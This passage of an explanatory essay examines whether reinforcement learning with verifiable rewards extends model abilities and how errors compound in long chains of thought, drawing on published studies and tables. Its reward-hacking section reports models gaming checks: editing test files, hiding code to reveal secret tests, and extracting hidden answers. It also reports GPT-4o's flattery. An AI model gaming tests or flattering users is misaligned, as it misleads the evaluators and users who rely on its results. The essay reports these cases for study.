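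(1/G) Σ A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x).

This makes above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to rare successes. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7, but if only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the hardest problems, where the model has most to learn. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 81% of groups of 16 will contain at least one success (1 − 0.9^16). If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, only about 0.16% of groups will, so training would need more than 600 groups, on average, to produce one the model can learn from.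 Very easy problems are also wasteful, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time gets all 16 solutions right in about 85% of groups.

If a blind spot leads the model to a wrong answer every time, this kind of training doesn't remove it, even though the checker marks every attempt as wrong.

A different reward rule can avoid this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave every wrong solution a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so when every attempt in a group failed, training made all of them less likely. After training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model could solve more problems in two harder sets within 256 attempts than before. Penalizing failures doesn't give the model a correct solution to learn from, so it can help only if some of the probability the failures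 lose goes to better solutions.

### Does RLVR extend what the base model can do?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't remove blind spots comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt, the trained models did much better than the base models (the models before RLVR), but the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

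The crossing can come earlier. The next table gives coverage (as a percentage) for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder American exam.

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
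| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap in the bottom row is two problems. On both tests, one attempt by the trained model did about as well as two by the base model. That is a modest gain, but it also removes the need for a verifier to pick the right one of two attempts.

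An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. It averages 16% with one attempt and will almost certainly solve both problems with 256. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, the one-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it gets.

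Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model lost four that its starting model could solve and gained one. The loss grew with longer training. Over 450 training steps on a different set of mathematics problems, single-attempt accuracy on unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

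Spending inference compute on extra attempts helps most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point and warns that ordinary RLVR can eliminate those occasional successes. Training a model for the best single answer may therefore reduce what users can gain from sampling many answers.

Coverage can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute these losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the probability that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, which is practically zero. More training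 on that problem can't improve coverage at 256 attempts, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a closer balance, with GRPO losing 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solving 5.4%. Counts like these include some noise. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 63% chance of being solved in a run of 256 attempts, so it can look "lost" or "newly solved" without any change in the model.

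Chen and colleagues also tried a method that trains mostly on problems the model rarely or never solves. Coverage at 256 attempts was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 16 problems to 19. This suggests much of the loss comes from how developers run RLVR, but it is only weak evidence that RLVR can go far beyond the base model.

The strongest evidence of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no training text could contain the solutions. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model,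 as the formula predicts.

They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, when the model still passed all of a puzzle's tests less than 0.01% of the time. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards from that point, the pass rate hardly improved for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. This is hard to call sharpening, since there had been no sampled success to sharpen. However, the puzzles all belonged to one family. In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped fairly well with harder variants and with new combinations of skills they had practised. They did worst when a problem needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat the same path forever.

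Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer than usual. They report that this extended the model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with shapes made of letters. They add that it is hard to tell why a new ability appeared when the training set is as large and mixed as ProRL's, so they built their own puzzles.

Cai and colleagues overcame the missing signal with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained that model on the stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then used ordinary GRPO. Across five models, average coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. So very few examples can be enough to get reinforcement learning started. But the new ideas came from the stronger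 model. The developer of the strongest available model would have no stronger model to learn from, and would have to get new ideas from people or from some other kind of search.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, depending on the base model. If the base model sometimes solves the whole problem, RLVR makes those solutions common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination, provided that a complete solution turns up during training. If a necessary skill is missing, the developer has to supply it some other way first. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)). In Qu's own tests on three small models, some versions that could reliably do every step still failed to improve because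 they never produced a full solution. A few examples of combining the steps fixed this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a controlled study, with real gains in coverage only when the tasks were hard for the model but not yet out of reach.

RLVR can therefore sometimes extend a base model, but it needs a first success, or partial credit that leads towards one, and a consistent blind spot provides neither. All of these studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models probably produce a first success on more problems, but the same calculation applies to the problems they never solve.

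### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The second complaint is about what the reward counts as a success. Yue and colleagues print a good example, a solution by a base model with no reinforcement learning, which they present as correct. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, is to find how many of a town's 900 people own all four kinds of item. Everyone owns candy hearts, and 195, 367 and 562 people own the other three items. There are 437 people who own exactly two kinds and 234 who own exactly three.

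The model's first attempt gave a negative number of people. It wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt produced the equation 900 = 1924, and it detected that error too. The third attempt gave the correct answer, 73.

However, the working contains two mistakes. The four ownership figures add up to 2,024, but the model wrote 1,924. It also wrote 805 for 437 + 468, which is 905. The mistakes cancel out when the model subtracts one number from the other. GRPO would reinforce both mistakes along with the rest of the solution.

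Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases make coverage a misleading measure, because a base model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. They counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

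This answers part of the sharpening argument, but probably not all of it. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems on an easy benchmark and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. If they counted chains like the one above as valid, their standard was lenient. They also found declining coverage in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as their judge and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but a judge of that size may miss subtle errors.

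Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning even though it never examines it. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ.

Suppose 30% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time (α) while unsound ones do so 20% of the time (β). Sound solutions then have an average advantage of about +1.0 and unsound ones about −0.4. An unsound solution that happens to be correct still gets as much credit as a sound one, but this is too rare to sustain the unsound method. Over many updates, sound reasoning should become more common.

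The proof assumes that α is larger than β, which is usually true in mathematics. But suppose that careful reasoning on some type of task is long and often contains a slip, so it succeeds 60% of the time, while a shortcut succeeds on 80% of the training questions. The signs would then reverse, and RLVR would train the model to use the shortcut. This would create a blind spot, because the model would rely on a method that fails on other questions.

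### Reward hacking

The most extreme shortcut is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to turn the block upside down. Language models do similar things with code. An outside evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file to make all the tests pass instead of fixing the program. Anthropic reduced the problem in Claude 4 by improving its training tasks, clarifying the rewards and monitoring for it.

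GRPO does not discourage a hack that the checker does not detect. If 15 honest attempts fail and one attempt cheats successfully, the cheat gets the same advantage of 3.9 that a real solution would. Harder tasks make this worse, because honest successes become rarer while a hole in the checker stays just as easy to exploit.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate, but the model cheated so much that METR could not give a reliable estimate of what it can do. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data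 remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

Some of the cheating was sophisticated. On one task, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same software set-up. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

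METR doesn't say that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Still, one would expect this kind of cheating from a model that has practised on imperfect checkers. It differs from the blind spots in the original objection because a model that looks for a hidden test suite is pursuing the wrong goal without making a mistake in its reasoning. More inference compute could make this worse, since a longer run gives the model more time to find a weakness in the checker. But if the developer notices the hack, there is a fairly clear remedy, which is to fix the checker or penalise the behaviour.

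### Tasks that a program cannot check

As *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out, RLVR is limited to tasks with checkable answers, but developers also use other kinds of reinforcement learning. According to Patel and AJ, they usually have a second model score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. OpenAI had more than 260 doctors write the rubrics for its HealthBench evaluation. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one of its models in over 20 subject areas, using fixed rules for some tasks and model judges for others.

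Brown cites Deep Research as proof that AI can do work of this kind. Patel and AJ also correct a common account of how it was trained. They say OpenAI used a mixture of tasks, some with known answers and some scored by a model with a rubric. Some of the tool's skill may have carried over from the tasks with known answers, so its success is weaker evidence than Brown suggested.

A model judge can also add its own blind spots. If it accepts a mistake that appears in every solution in a group, all the solutions score the same and the mistake stays. If only some solutions contain the mistake and the judge scores them higher, training makes the mistake more common. Human judges can cause a similar problem. Patel and AJ attribute the flattery of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, partly to reinforcement learning on users' preferences, which rewarded the model for agreeing with them.

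Other researchers try to do without a judge. *Escaping the Verifier* has the model learn to reason from expert demonstrations. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a chain of thought for reducing the model's uncertainty about the text it has to predict, and some versions give extra weight to the words the model finds hardest. These methods could extend training to almost any subject with good written examples, but the reward is only as good as those examples. If the experts share a misconception, the method will reward reasoning that leads to it, so the model can learn people's errors here as it does in pretraining.

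### How much does a model learn from each attempt?

Even a perfect checker provides very little information about a long piece of work if it only reports a pass or a fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which compares how much information a model receives per token it processes in the two stages of training.

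In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token at every step. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, but Ord estimates that each token carries only about 3 bits once the model can predict most text fairly well, because the next token is less of a surprise. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model has to finish the whole attempt before it learns the result, which carries at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for a task that takes a million tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

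A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, when the success rate is 50%. For a success rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.0015 bits at 0.01%, because an expected failure provides almost no information.

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning is likely to make models very good at the tasks they train on but not much better at others. He gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing programs, where an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that the developers had no particular interest in. If he is right, training on mathematics and code would leave most of a model's blind spots in other areas unchanged.

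Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that training may fall short of them in either stage. He adds that partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment.

The Manufactoria experiment supports the point about partial credit, since scoring each test case separately gave the model the start it needed. The amount of information a model needs from training also depends on what it is learning. A model that already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem needs only about 10 bits to identify the best one. This could explain how the Qwen team got a noticeable improvement from fewer than 4,000 questions. Patel and AJ, who report that figure, add that choosing suitable questions took a great deal of computation. On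 this view, reinforcement learning needs little information to select among existing abilities but a lot to build a new one. This view fits the evidence on coverage better than Ord's ratio does alone.

The evidence is mixed on how broadly reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities. Patel and AJ give the example of o3, which became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. The skill combines zooming in, calculation and long reasoning, all of which o3 had learned for other purposes. But in the bouncing-ball tests, training helped least with problems that needed a new kind of insight. Both results are compatible with the idea that general working habits transfer well and specific insights don't.

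### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to check its work?

Checking would be the most useful habit to transfer, because it could help with errors that no one had specifically trained the model to avoid. One sign that RLVR encourages checking is that answers often become longer and more accurate together, as they did during R1-Zero's training. When developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), they raised its answer limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off. However, the length of the answers doesn't show what the extra tokens were used for.

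Qu summarises a more direct study by Gandhi and colleagues of four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits at the start improved less under the same reinforcement learning. More pretraining on text full of these habits made later reinforcement learning work much better for such models. The base model that noticed it had calculated a negative number of townspeople is another sign that the habit of checking results can exist before reinforcement learning starts.

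In this case the sharpening theory supports the case for more inference compute. Suppose a model checks its work in a tenth of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Checking then has a positive average advantage, so RLVR will make it more common. Wen and colleagues use the same calculation for sound reasoning; here α and β are the success rates with and without checking. A habit that was rare in the base model could become routine and help with every later problem.

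If a model can't detect a certain kind of error even when it checks for it, attempts that include the check succeed no more often than the others. In the same formula, α then equals β and the average advantage is zero, so RLVR neither reinforces checking for that error nor teaches the model how to do it. Consistent with this, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changed how models answered arithmetic problems without reshaping their internal representations of reasoning errors.

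The townspeople example contains both kinds of error. The model caught a negative number of people and a false equation because it could recognise both as impossible. It did not recheck the sum of 1,924, which looked like an ordinary number, and used it again in its final attempt. Reinforcement learning could make the model check for impossible results more often. It could teach the model to recheck ordinary-looking results only if, in some attempts, the model added the numbers again, got 2,024, and did better as a result.

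## Do errors compound as a reasoning chain gets longer?

The objection's third premise is that an error in a chain of thought affects later steps. In the townspeople problem, for example, the model reused its wrong sum in the final attempt. The best-known version of this premise is Yann LeCun's formula, which implies that a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

### LeCun's formula

Suppose that a model makes an error at each step with probability e, and that a single error ruins the answer. The model gets through one step with probability 1 − e, through two with probability (1 − e)(1 − e), and through n steps with probability

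P(success) = (1 − e)^n.

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. The chance of success halves about every ln 2 / e steps, or every 70 steps when e is 1% and every 700 when it is 0.1%. In a 2023 talk, LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed".

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real models fit the assumptions. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and gets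 the right answer half the time, the formula implies an error rate below 0.007% per token. Chains of thought contain visible mistakes far more often than that, which means that many of those mistakes don't prevent a correct answer.

People have also drawn opposite lessons from the same formula. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post from 2023, quotes a commenter called Razied, who complained that halving the error rate, an outstanding achievement, would merely double the length of a coherent text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for length instead. If p is the accuracy of one step, the longest chain that succeeds with probability s has

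H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

If a chain must succeed 50% of the time, raising the per-step success rate p from 90% to 99% extends its maximum length from about 7 steps to 69, and raising p to 99.9% extends it to 693. The last improvement raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point but makes the chain ten times longer. Whether this is encouraging depends on how long developers can keep cutting the error rate by large factors.

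Razied also gave a reason to expect that a model won't recover from its errors. A chess book never says that White has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. If a model trained on such books makes this mistake, it has no examples of how to continue, so it treats the false statement as true and moves further from sensible chess. To learn to recover, it would need a huge collection of its own mistakes with corrections. Razied later tried a game with GPT-4, which made legal moves for more than 20 turns, then lost track of the position and suggested three illegal moves.

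The writer Gwern replied in the comments that models already recover from errors. In a chain of thought, a model sometimes writes a wrong answer, revises it and ends with the right one, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun's argument accepted this but said that as a model writes more, its text becomes exponentially less probable as human writing, and that the model has little training on how to continue such unusual text. The post's author answered that a chain of thought doesn't have to be something a person would probably have written, as long as each step makes sense given the last.

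Reinforcement learning weakens Razied's point further. RLVR rewards solutions in which the model recovers from its own mistakes, so developers don't have to write the corrections by hand, at least when the task has a checker and the model sometimes corrects the mistake.

### Adding recovery, then blind spots

Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a model in which a chain is either on track or off track. At each step, a chain on track goes off with probability e, and a chain off track returns with probability r. In the long run, as many chains return as leave. If p is now the share on track, then pe = (1 − p)r, which gives

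p = r / (e + r).

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, about 91% of chains are on track at any time after the first few dozen steps, however long they run. A chain that goes off track typically takes ten steps to recover. Even with a recovery rate of 1%, half the chains would be on track at any time in the long run. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the recovery rate is zero. Miranda suggests testing which model fits real systems better but reports no results, so these rates are only illustrations.

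Under the premise about blind spots, some errors are unrecoverable. Suppose that, in addition to ordinary errors, an unrecoverable one occurs with probability 0.05% per step. The chance of avoiding such an error is about 95% over 100 steps, 61% over 1,000 and under 1% over 10,000. The next table gives the chance that a chain is on track when it ends.

| Steps | No recovery | Recovery from all errors | Recovery from ordinary errors only |
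|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 55% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 91% | 0.6% |

Only about one error in 21 is unrecoverable here, but those errors determine what happens to long chains. Halving the rate of ordinary errors would raise the 91% to 95% without preventing the eventual collapse. Halving the rate of unrecoverable errors would double the length at which half the chains have avoided one, from about 1,400 steps to 2,800. The objection therefore depends on the rate of unrecoverable errors, and a count of all the mistakes in a model's chains of thought is a poor measure of that rate.

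As models improve, they may get better at avoiding errors without getting better at correcting them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones lie deeper and are harder for the model to correct. If that is right, a model could become much more accurate on short tasks while hardly improving on long ones. The hypothesis has not yet been established.

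A constant rate of unrecoverable errors also describes blind spots poorly, because a blind spot affects some problems and not others. Suppose half of all tasks never touch a model's blind spots and the other half carry a 0.1% risk of an unrecoverable error at each step. The average risk is still 0.05% per step, but after 10,000 steps about 50% of chains have avoided an unrecoverable error, compared with under 1% if every task carried the average risk. Concentrated blind spots therefore put a ceiling on overall accuracy, as the objection predicts, rather than causing the total collapse that LeCun's formula predicts.

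### Do past errors cause new ones?

If errors in a chain are not independent, a long chain can be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, as well as more reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

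Without a chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the main group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just the result of earlier mistakes carrying over into later totals.

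To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the history had little effect on their accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and making the models larger did not solve this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

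Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same regardless of how many errors were in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward the right answer rather than the likely continuation. However, the set-up removed their earlier thinking between turns, and their new thinking did not refer to their previous answers. The result shows that a reasoning model can avoid being misled by its answers from earlier turns, but the objection's third premise is about a single chain of thought, where a wrong early step could still affect the rest.

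In a test closer to that question, the researchers measured how many additions each model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six without a chain of thought, but R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step. This rate includes only the errors that GPT-5 did not correct, which are the ones that matter, but the steps were extremely easy. A transformer could in theory do many of the additions in parallel, so the researchers also tested the models on multiplying chains of matrices. There too, thinking greatly increased the number of steps the models could complete.

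Two attempts to fix self-conditioning in the original task had different results. Showing models only their most recent turns kept them accurate for longer, because fewer of their earlier mistakes remained in context. This works for a running total, where the last value is enough, but not for a task that depends on something from much earlier. Prompting the models to recheck their totals did not solve the problem. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context space, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

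*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple equation for errors that cause more errors. If the error rate would be q without any past mistakes, and each expected past mistake adds c to it, the rate at step t is approximately

q_t = q(1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q at 0.1% and c at 1%, the error rate is about 0.3% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. The paper offers the equation only as an intuition and does not fit it to data, but experiments have found declines of this general shape. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models replaced letters, added integers and multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Accuracy fell more sharply with length than it would have with a constant error rate, and the data ruled out independent errors for every combination of model and task.

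*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how much recovery can depend on the set-up. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with thinking turned off, received 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers and say whether it had already seen the record's code. In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, it never misnumbered a record. But its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some later repeats were much further apart.

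Serval then changed the history by adding 10 to one of the record numbers the model had written. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The rate of unrecoverable errors therefore depends on the model's tools and prompts as well as the model itself.

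Studies of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, suggest that errors also carry over in more realistic tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that leaves a filter out of an early database query and builds everything else on the resulting table, so its report may be consistent but wrong. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, failures specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of errors for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that spread to later turns. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, though they warn that such judgments are subjective.

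These percentages cover only failed runs, so they can't give a recovery rate. If an agent made an early mistake and repaired it, the run would usually count as a success and be left out. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) measured recovery more directly, in simulated environments where each action has a fixed result. Agents that chose the best-looking next step rarely succeeded after an early mistake, while agents that evaluated whole sequences of future actions recovered consistently, wherever the first mistake occurred.

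### Errors at a few key tokens

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer. Most tokens in a chain of thought, such as the second half of a long word, are easy to predict, and a slip in many of the others would do no harm. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at "key tokens", which make up 5% to 10% of the text and mark the important decisions. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, their formula is

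P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate elsewhere.

The chance that a text is correct depends mostly on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the total number of tokens, n. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, with a 1% error rate at key tokens and no errors elsewhere. If 9% of the tokens are key, there are 900 of them, and the chance of a correct text is about 0.01%. If k grows as the square root of n, there are only 100, and the chance is 37%. If k stops growing at 50, the chance is 61% and does not fall further as the text gets longer.

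Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n, but they made no measurements of their own. Their main figure, 9%, comes from a study that counted the tokens that became much easier to predict when a model could see distant context, not the tokens at which a mistake ruins the answer. If the share were fixed at 9%, k would grow in proportion to n, and the decline would still be exponential, though about 11 times slower. It is plausible that k grows more slowly than n in an essay that elaborates on a few decisions, but less so in a long proof or program, where a new line can introduce a new kind of mistake.

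Later experiments support the narrower claim that a few tokens cause most failures. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) searched solutions to math problems for single tokens at which the chance of reaching the right answer drops sharply. In 18 of 19 comparisons, restarting failed solutions from just before the first such token corrected more of them than restarting from just before a later point, where the chance of success had already reached zero. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) found that replacing tokens it had identified as critical raised accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

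*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested whether failures were avoidable by having the model continue several times from the last valid part of each failed chain. In a substantial share of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model had the ability and had made an unlucky choice. Failures that persisted across all the continuations are better candidates for blind spots. In both kinds of experiment, the researchers used the known answer to work out where to restart, whereas a model working alone would have to find that point without it.

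### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The experiments above used artificial tasks or single solutions. METR's measurements of time horizons cover a broader range of work. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used these measurements to test something close to LeCun's formula.

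Ord's model has one parameter, the hazard rate h, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far. If h is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−ht),

and the 50% time horizon is ln 2 / h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% per minute of human work. METR's later estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR itself did not consider robust, would imply about 0.1%.

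On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. A 99% success rate would require tasks about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon, or under a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

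People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half and over 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord says a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but this seems to be a slip. His own squaring rule gives 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 and only 0.4% at 12, so the contrast with people is larger than he suggested.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

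S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and κ sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that his own hypothesis was probably wrong. He puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, λ changed a great deal but κ hardly changed. Newer models were less likely to fail at every stage of a task, but the way their success rates fell with task length was still less favourable than it is for people.

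Jacob Hilton had meanwhile proposed a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task contains more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In his model, each part of a task has a random difficulty, and the agent succeeds if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest part. The agent's ability is the highest of n_M random draws, and the task's difficulty is the highest of n_T draws from the same distribution. The highest draw of all is equally likely to be any of them, so

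P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to the task's length t, this becomes 1 / (1 + t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. The next table compares the models for an agent or person with a horizon of one hour.

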